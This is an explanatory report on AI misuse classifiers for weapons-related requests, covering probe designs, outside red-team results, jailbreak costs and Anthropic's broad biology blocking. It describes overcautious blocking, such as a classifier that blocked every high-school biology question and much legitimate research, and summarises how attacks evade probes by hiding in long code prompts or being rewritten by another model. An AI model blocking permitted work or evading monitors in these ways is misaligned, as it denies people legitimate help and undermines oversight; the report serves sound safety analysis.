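Some of these differences may come from differences in traffic. The study's chart shows refusal rates for the first week after each system went live, so the systems were handling different users and chatbots.

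WildChat does not solve this problem, because equal refusal rates on a public set of conversations evidently don't guarantee equal rates on a company's own service. The team set the thresholds of the older design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic the older design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The difference strengthens the case for the exchange classifier, which had fewer vulnerabilities even though it refused about half as much.

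### Long inputs

Also in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. In their cascade, by contrast, the probe alone clears exchanges with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model classifies only the uncertain cases in between. Passing about 8% of cases to the language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error are wide.

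In tests, the team also hid attacks in very long prompts made up mostly of ordinary computer code. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the harmful part was such a small share of the text.

Taking the highest value of a moving average, as Anthropic's researchers had proposed in 2025, reduced the misses to 1.7%. But this probe flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, because every additional token is another chance for a high score. The design that the Google team preferred missed 3.0% and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. It uses the highest score from short windows of text, and within each window it gives more weight to tokens it has learned are important.

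Cunningham and colleagues truncated exchanges to 20,000 tokens when comparing probes, so those results don't show how their probe handles much longer exchanges. In a cascade like theirs, misses on long inputs would matter more than false alarms, because the second stage can still clear false alarms.

Jailbreaks still got past the better designs. The preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with publicly known methods and 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.7% of the first kind and 21% of the second.

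### Sensitive words and similar requests

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) addressed false alarms on technical vocabulary. Two members of the team had led the work on Anthropic's January system. The team found that the system's method of training probes still produced these false alarms, even with plenty of harmless scientific text in the training data. They blamed the loss function, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

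Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text, so that several windows have to score highly to trigger a flag. The windows overlap, which weakens this requirement because one extreme token can raise all eight scores. The method also penalises scores that jump up and down on harmless training examples.

With false positives fixed at 1%, the new method raised the detection rate by a relative 35.55% over the earlier probes. A probe that had caught 50% of harmful exchanges, for example, would now catch about 68%. In the chemical tests, the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between training runs on two of the three open-weight models, and about the same size on the third.

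He and colleagues acknowledge that the probe still does worse in long expert conversations full of technical terms. They also tested it only on fixed attacks, not against people who knew how it worked and adapted to it.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) examined the same difficulty using pairs of requests that shared a topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The tests used five open-weight models and were not specific to CBRN. Probes trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests separated new examples of both almost perfectly. On the 70 pairs in the main test, the same probes at the same thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

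The probes had rarely blocked anything in XSTest, a public set of harmless requests chosen to be hard for safeguards. A probe can therefore have a low error rate on a general test and a very high one for people who work on a sensitive subject. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it. Anthropic's training data already includes harmless science close to the restricted subjects, so its probe should do better, but the company has not published a test of this kind.

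### Model updates and the cost of running probes

A probe is trained on one chatbot's activations, so updating the chatbot can make the probe less reliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes mostly kept working after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, but often became unreliable after further training. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any such training. An adjustment that took little compute and used no new labelled examples repaired every probe that needed repair.

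The claim that probes add almost no overhead also needs some qualification. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how a probe affected a working service. The probe monitors Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI, and detects both cyberattack requests and harmful answers.

The team ran the model on four graphics processors and held back each piece of text until the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once, running the probe on one of the same processors reduced output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. The probe itself needs little computation, but moving and scheduling the data adds overhead that a count of operations leaves out.

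Alfano and colleagues also compared the designs of several companies' probes:

| Developer | Calculation at each token | How the probe combines tokens | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Moving average | One turn of the conversation |
| Google | Small neural network | Highest weighted average over short windows | The whole text |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Weighted average in which older tokens fade | One turn of the conversation |
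| Reflection AI | Small neural network | A memory that it updates at every token | A single request, action or explanation |

The narrower labels helped Reflection AI's probe locate the harmful part of a long session, which matters if the system is to let through a safe reply that follows a harmful request. Probes trained with one label per session were slightly better at detecting that a session contained harm, but much worse at locating it.

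At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a classifier. At a 1% threshold, the probe detected 65.0%. Detection can therefore fall sharply when a provider has to keep false alarms rare. These thresholds aren't directly comparable with a 0.05% flag rate on ordinary queries, because the harmless sessions in this test were long and often close to the boundary.

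Alfano and colleagues write that a probe for biological weapons would need its own training data, policy and tests.

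## What outside testers have measured, 2025 to 2026

Most published error rates for weapons classifiers come from companies' own tests, using test sets the companies chose. Outside testers report attack success rates from about 2% to 100%. Much of this spread exists because they attacked different targets and defined success differently. Few of them measured a classifier separately from the chatbot it protects.

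### Hours of expert effort

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, its red team had found one in every system it had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the first one's protection against biological misuse took ten minutes of expert time, and breaking the second one's took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. But the tester used a public attack on the first system and had to develop a new one for the second, so the ten minutes leave out the time someone else spent discovering the public attack. Ten minutes is still a realistic measure of the danger, since a criminal could have used the same attack.

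Davies (2025), who leads the red team, calls the time a jailbreak takes "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* and shows that it depends heavily on the subject. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a thirtyfold gap that is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours.

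Davies attributes the better results to targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers. This work covers only a narrow set of requests, which helps explain why public claims conflict. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while users post its new model's harmful answers on other subjects within days of release.

In a public attack competition, how capable a model was had only a weak relationship to how well it resisted attacks. Scores on a hard science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The competition covered many kinds of misuse, so this is only indirect evidence about biology.

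AISI's testers also had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with no safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its monitors. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. The number of hours a jailbreak takes also doesn't show whether the provider would have banned the attacker first, as OpenAI said it would have in reply to the jailbreak AISI found in 2025.

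Better tools could shorten these times. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team using its own software to get instructions for a lethal mixture from an unnamed AI system. The team needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT.

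The institute's findings weaken Anthropic's argument that successful jailbreaks tend to make a chatbot's answers worse. AISI says its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information it provides may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

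### What the US government's testers have made public

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work, but no known public report says how often its attacks on a weapons classifier succeeded or how long they took. Much of the public information comes from the companies. OpenAI says that CAISI has evaluated its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year. These evaluations measure what a model can do, not what gets past its safeguards.

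Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes weaknesses that government testers found in the company's early classifiers, including one that let attackers avoid detection entirely. Anthropic fixed these weaknesses. The testers also developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak, which led the company to make deeper changes instead of only blocking that attack.

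The UK AI Security Institute says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outside testing finds faults the companies had missed. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of attacks that failed.

In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint evaluation of the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws. The evaluation did not cover biological or chemical weapons.

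### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. FAR.AI describes the difference in cost as more than a hundredfold, which implies that the cheapest jailbreak cost less than about $140.

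The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost, and an organised group could afford to spend more. The ranking also leaves out the harmless requests each system blocks. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and a system that refuses nearly everything on a subject will be hard to jailbreak there.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the findings were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic said the results reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, did not respond.

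FAR.AI had earlier worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI found that GPT-5's CBRN safeguards were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

OpenAI also pays outsiders for jailbreaks. In July 2026 it raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety challenges (OpenAI, 2026). Partial success may earn a smaller reward. By this definition, a system can give some forbidden answers without counting as fully broken, whereas many success rates reported in the press count every such answer.

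### Where Cisco's 88% comes from

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* cited attack success rates of up to 88% in its headline. The article combines two pieces of work by Cisco, which makes networking and security products. In one, which the Wall Street Journal had reported, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The Next Web gives no success rate for that test.

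The 88% comes from a general safety test that Cisco published in May. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models on many kinds of harm, including hate speech, profanity and bad specialist advice. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The success rates for some of the models were:

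| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The ranking of models changes with the type of attack. Nova 2 Lite did about as badly as the worst version of Grok on single prompts but had the best result of all 15 models in conversations. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in Grok halved the attacks' success rate in conversations.

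None of these percentages is a miss rate for a weapons classifier. Conley and Chang say they measured the underlying models, not finished products with content filters. They also chose prompts that were likely to draw harmful answers, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users receive them.

The conversation test also includes too few attacks to show how a model handles any one kind of harm. Most combinations of model and harm had only five attacks. If all five failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

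The five-turn test is more relevant to biological weapons, because it shows that testers could get such answers from three leading chatbots. Estimating how often classifiers miss such requests would require knowing how many conversations failed, and judging the risk would require knowing whether the answers were accurate. Amy Chang, who co-wrote the May study, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough, which matches AISI's experience. The Next Web's article includes no reply from the companies to Cisco's findings.

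When testers try a finished product, a refusal could come from the chatbot or from the classifier. LatchBio says its earlier biosecurity benchmark could not separate the two. In August 2026, after the French company Mistral released a safety classifier called Shieldstral, LatchBio adapted the benchmark to test classifiers directly. It stated its conclusion in the title of the resulting paper, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. LatchBio tested classifiers that anyone can download, so the result doesn't show how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's private systems work.

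### Twenty-seven models and 2,500 answers about terrorism

*Guardrails Under Test* mainly describes a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to questions covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each test was a single question, with no jailbreak or follow-up.

About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. To measure this, software ran searches equivalent to each question and collected what a competent person could have found. The organisation then graded the difference between those results and the model's answer. This is a stricter standard than counting every answer that complies. The models refused completely in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content.

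The benchmark provides little evidence about weapons classifiers, because 23 of the 27 models had open weights and users can run such models without any classifier. Someone had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the 27, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model answered the same number of questions and every compliant answer from those two was useful, the rate of useful help among the other 25 would be about 28%.

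The results again varied by subject. In Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers cover chemical weapons, so the low figure may partly reflect how few of the models had such protection.

Fifteen models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, including some for explosives. Each model gave about 92 answers, and these counts don't distinguish a model that failed once from one that failed every time.

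Compliance with otherwise identical requests ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the purpose the user stated. A classifier that judges only content should in principle be less sensitive to the stated purpose, because the dangerous part of the answer stays the same, but the study did not test this.

Tech Against Terrorism describes its figures as a lower bound, because a real user could ask again or try a jailbreak. That description is reasonable for the models as tested, but a company that puts a classifier in front of its model might do better. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the organisation concluded that whether a model was open or closed was not the main difference between safer and less safe models. Its announcement includes no replies from developers.

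### Whether an answer is any use

Judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon usually takes an expert. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes chatbot conversations that alarmed such experts. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, was testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company when the chatbot described how to plan a massacre.

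This evidence is stronger than an automated score in one way, because experts judged the exchanges. But the scientists shared only a little over a dozen, presumably the worst ones, so we can't calculate a rate from them. Experts also know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, which novices may be unable to do. Relman's test took place before release, so the public version may have had stronger safeguards.

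Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* gives the companies' replies. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. OpenAI said one of the examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Google said its newer models would refuse some of the more serious prompts. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because publishing the full conversations could be dangerous.

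Testers have also measured what people achieve with a model's help. AISI asked people without relevant expertise to write a laboratory plan for a virus experiment. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. Carrying out a feasible plan would still take much more than writing it. OpenAI's hour-long quizzes in 2025 had found no large benefit to novices.

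### How one system can have very different success rates

The table shows the effect of these choices on the results for one invented chatbot. At first, 5% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeed, and an expert would judge a quarter of those answers useful. The provider then adds a classifier that blocks 90% of harmful answers, whether or not they are useful. The table assumes that attempts are independent.

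| What the tester reports | Chatbot alone | Chatbot with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single attempts that produce a harmful answer | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of questions with a harmful answer within 20 attempts | 64% | 10% |
| Share of questions with a useful answer within 20 attempts | 22% | 2.5% |
| Chance of useful answers to all five questions in a project | 0.05% | About one in 100 million |

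A headline could accurately report the success rate for the chatbot alone as either 5% or 64%. The last row is more relevant to the risk of a weapons project, but its figures greatly understate that risk because a universal jailbreak would probably work on all five questions. The chance of completing the project then depends mostly on whether the attacker can find one, which AISI and FAR.AI try to measure.

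The wording of the prompts also affects the results. Enkrypt AI's *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models* tested ten models on CBRN questions and found attack success rates from 18.9% to 84.3%. One style of prompt worked 38.2% of the time and another 81.7%. Enkrypt AI is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these weaknesses.

### Shootings and bombings

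Even a perfect CBRN classifier would not stop a chatbot from helping with most mass killings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Their researchers posed as users who showed an interest in violence and asked ten popular chatbots about scenarios that included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings.

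Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its answers.

CCDH and CNN tested the chatbots the public uses, so their results include the effect of any filters that were running. But the 100% for Perplexity isn't comparable with Cisco's 88%, because the two tests counted different things. CCDH and CNN counted help such as a map of a school campus, which is harmless to give to most people and becomes dangerous only because of what the user has said. Security Management reports no replies from the companies.

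A classifier for CBRN weapons is not designed to flag such a conversation. Anthropic's published constitution for chemical weapons lists crimes unrelated to chemistry as harmless, so its classifier should give a question about rifles a low score even if the user is planning a shooting. Claude's relatively good result is therefore more likely to come from its refusal training or other safeguards.

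A CBRN attack could kill far more people than a shooting, but guns and explosives are much easier to obtain. Tech Against Terrorism links more than 70 deaths to real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an assistant. Extending a weapons classifier to firearms would require new rules and training data, because hunters, novelists and sports shooters ask many of the same questions as attackers.

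## Blocking most of biology, and the cost to legitimate users, 2026

A classifier that covers more subjects also blocks more people who have ordinary reasons to ask about them. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons.

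### Why the narrow block no longer seemed enough

At the launch, Anthropic said it made the change because it had become concerned that well-resourced groups would use its models for very dangerous biological research, and because the models had become better at practical scientific tasks.

One of its examples tested how well models predict the effect of genetic changes on the outer shell of a virus that delivers gene therapies. Anthropic's newest models outperformed specialised protein models, although the company had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone with bad intentions design a dangerous virus. The test is limited evidence of that danger because, as Anthropic acknowledges, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

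In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The only protection it listed against that danger was to keep monitoring what its models could do. By August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere.

A narrow classifier is less likely to catch trained scientists than novices. A novice might ask for a complete set of instructions, but an experienced team may need help only with individual steps that also occur in vaccine or drug research. To catch those requests, a classifier also has to flag legitimate requests about that research.

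Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate risky research from harmless biology accurately enough. Waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months. By blocking nearly all biology, the company could release the model immediately to programmers and others who rarely needed it for biology.

At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. This disrupts users less than a refusal, since they still get an answer from a capable model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure also includes triggers for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Like the earlier flag rates, it is an average over all users, so it is little help in estimating how often biologists were flagged.

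### Harmless questions under the launch classifier

In June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous tester, measured the effect on harmless questions. The tester took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and sent them to Fable 5 one at a time.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
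| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, which is good evidence that Fable 5's extra safeguards caused the blocks. The tester reported an overall false-positive rate of 36%, but that figure depends on the mix of subjects. The rate was 72% among the half of the questions related to biology, chemistry or medicine.

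The tester also emphasised that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions on each subject, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two subjects were equally likely to be blocked, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. The evidence for a high block rate in school biology is stronger, since 15 blocks out of 15 imply a true rate of at least about 80% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation treats the questions as a random sample, though the tester used the first 15 in each set.

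These results fit Anthropic's statement that it deliberately made the classifier very broad, and the complaint that Fable 5 refused routine diagnoses and medical exam questions. Earlier classifiers were more selective but still flagged many harmless questions about advanced science.

Fallbacks also made it harder for outsiders to evaluate Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, a separate log recorded the switch but the answer did not mention it, so an evaluator who didn't check the log could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Most evaluators used the API instead, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Fable 5's score on a biology test could therefore count blocked questions as failures.

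The pseudonymous tester warned that when one AI agent directs several others, an error from a single blocked request can halt the whole job.

### How the August revision worked

Anthropic announced a revised classifier on 7 August. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in detail, and had asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then generated new training data from the constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

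If the rules don't mention interpreting a blood test, for instance, the training data may contain few examples of it. The classifier may then treat a patient's question like a toxicologist's because they use many of the same words.

Anthropic illustrates the revision with a diagram that orders content from clearly harmless, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. The classifier diverts everything past a boundary that Anthropic places inside the harmless region, so it also blocks a band of content just short of dual-use. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and acknowledges that its content is very likely harmless. The margin was very wide at launch, and the August revision narrowed it.

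The margin is there because a classifier's scores are imperfect and attackers try to lower them. Suppose a dual-use request normally scores 0.8, but disguised wording reduces its score to 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would miss the disguised version. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it, but would also divert every harmless request that scored between 0.4 and 0.7.

If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, it would have given up some of this protection. Retraining can avoid that loss by lowering the scores of harmless requests. Anthropic says the classifier became better at separating harmless from dual-use requests. But Anthropic's diagram has no scale, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separation and how much from accepting a smaller margin.

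### What the 85% figure leaves unknown

In Anthropic's testing, the revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company expected users to notice the difference mostly in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. It also said health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

Anthropic did not publish the rate before the 85% fall. If 2% of sessions had triggered a biology fallback, the new rate would be 0.3%, or 30,000 in every ten million sessions. If the old rate was 0.2%, the new figure would be 3,000.

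The company also hasn't said how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more of the content it is meant to catch. The 85% fall is consistent with very different answers to both questions. In the hypothetical cases below, the launch classifier diverts 1,000 biology requests and the revised one diverts 150 of them. "In scope" means harmful or dual-use under Anthropic's rules.

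| In scope among the original 1,000 | In scope and still diverted | Out of scope and still diverted | Share of remaining fallbacks that are mistaken | In scope but now missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 67% | 0 |
| 140 | 140 | 10 | 7% | 0 |
| 300 | 150 | 0 | 0% | 150 |

If more than 15% of the original fallbacks were in scope, the revised classifier must be missing some that the old one caught. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" flags such content but gives no detection rate, so its statement doesn't show whether this is happening.

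### What Fable still diverted in late 2026

The August revision did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but researchers in biology and chemistry could use them only on Opus-class models.

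Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, kept the same restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* does not recommend Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 for professional biology research or drug development. It tells users to expect fallbacks on "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries, including those about drug design.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a researcher may trigger a fallback by asking a harmless question about a paper that contains restricted material. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again.

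Anthropic also charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says that charging for them helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It justifies the charge by saying that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it gives no rates. Its definition of a false positive excludes blocked dual-use research.

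Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer restrictions. Benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

A gap of 0.7 points over a whole test can hide a large loss in a few subjects. Anthropic lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 on protein design, which is much closer to the restricted work, but lists no score for Fable 5.2.

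On the same protein test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, better than the previous Mythos model's 79.1%. Falling back to a weaker model protects against misuse only as long as that model is actually weaker or has effective safeguards. Fable's biology requests go to the older Opus 5, which has its own safeguards. As Opus models improve, the protection will depend more on their classifiers and less on their limited ability.

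### Exemptions for vetted users

Professional biologists can seek an exemption from these restrictions. According to its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic had exempted up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company, a few hundred other users, and US government users with security clearances. It vets exempt users manually. These exemptions applied to earlier models, which Anthropic considered less dangerous than Fable 5.

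When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give a small number of researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By late August it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work". This wording suggests some restrictions remain.

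OpenAI has several access routes for different users. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's main models for legitimate biology, and asks them to describe themselves and their planned work. An older scheme is open to select institutions with service agreements with the company. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it considers applicants' biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

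OpenAI also restricts its most capable life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible institutions. When the company announced its life sciences models in April, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve access for organisations that did legitimate research, worked to improve human health and had strong security controls. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that people who defend against biological threats should have a meaningful advantage from advanced AI, which requires giving vetted partners abilities that others don't get.

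### Judging the person instead of the text

A content classifier has to treat identical requests the same way, whoever sends them. Vetting uses evidence from outside the conversation, such as the user's employer, laboratory and project, so the provider can treat a vaccine developer and an attacker differently.

Vetting users can greatly reduce the risk of answering dual-use questions. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask for dual-use help has hostile intent, and that a vetting programme admits half of the legitimate applicants and 1% of the hostile ones. About one in five million of the people admitted would then be hostile, but half of the legitimate applicants would remain blocked.

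Most of these programmes are designed for organisations, so they are likely to exclude some people without a large institution behind them. A student, an independent researcher or a small company may have an equally good reason to ask for access but less evidence to offer. Access can also depend on governments. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the US government's approval.

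Vetting creates a new danger. Someone who gets past a classifier once may fail on the next question, but someone wrongly given an exemption doesn't need a jailbreak for any request it covers. Even a correct decision can lead to trouble later if the person's intentions change, a colleague uses the account or a criminal steals the password. The case of the working scientists whom Anthropic blocked also suggests that a scientific career doesn't rule out misuse.

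The danger grows with the number of exempt users. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *q* of misusing an exemption or losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one such incident is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance of at least one incident is about 3% for 300 users and 63% for 10,000. Few of these incidents would involve anyone who wanted a weapon. But a provider that exempts a whole organisation relies on that organisation to control who uses its accounts.

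Providers try to limit this risk by monitoring exempt users after the fact. By default, Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. For organisations that don't want Anthropic to hold their data, it is developing a system that runs automated checks on conversations stored in their own infrastructure. OpenAI also monitors the organisations it exempts.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

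Anthropic's case for broad blocking is that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, while a mistaken fallback usually costs someone a somewhat worse answer. Let *p* be the probability that a request comes from an attacker. Let *H* be the expected harm that a fallback prevents when the request does come from an attacker, and *c* the cost when it doesn't. Diverting the request is worthwhile if

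$$p\,H > (1-p)\,c$$

*H* depends only on how much more the stronger model would help an attacker than the weaker one would. If both would help equally, *H* is zero and the fallback achieves nothing.

For school biology, *H* is close to zero because the answers are in any textbook. Blocking these questions had almost no direct benefit, so the argument for blocking them is that it got Fable 5 to other users sooner. That argument weakened as the weeks passed, and the August revision was designed to remove most of these blocks.

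Professional research is harder to judge because both *H* and *c* are high. Anthropic's own results give some idea of what researchers lose when this work is blocked. The company reported in June that its protein design experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. In August, Anthropic presented further results from Mythos and Opus models in *Claude accelerates protein design* and acknowledged that it was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model.

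Suppose that blocking a legitimate research request costs $200 in lost work, and blocking an attacker's request prevents $100 million of expected harm. Blocking is worthwhile if more than about one request in 500,000 comes from an attacker. Under the invented vetting figures above, and assuming one request per person, the provider should block unvetted users and help vetted ones. If the expected harm prevented were $10 million instead, the break-even point would be one in 50,000, and the provider should help both groups.

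Critics of broad blocking can also argue that controls on buying specialised materials, such as synthetic genes, work better because they would affect fewer people. Those controls are valuable, but a chatbot might help a buyer get around them, as SecureBio's tests of an early GPT-6.2 Astra suggested, so chatbots still need safeguards.

The decision depends heavily on *H*, which outsiders have little evidence to estimate. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, a September 2026 critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, the company's conclusions on chemical and biological risks rest largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had given outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as AI acting autonomously, but had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The critique calls for outside experts to check the main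 claims or assess the risks themselves.

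## How providers report performance, and the classifiers that were not running

In a safeguards report published in May 2025 and risk reports published in February and August 2026, Anthropic argued that its safeguards keep the risk of chemical and biological attacks low. The argument relies heavily on weapons classifiers. In August 2026, the company disclosed that these classifiers had not run for eleven months on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors.

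### The forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic considered the most likely danger to be an attacker getting past its classifiers with a universal jailbreak that anyone could find through an internet search and that left the model's answers detailed and accurate. It expected such jailbreaks to be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer, and did not promise that its classifiers would stop everyone.

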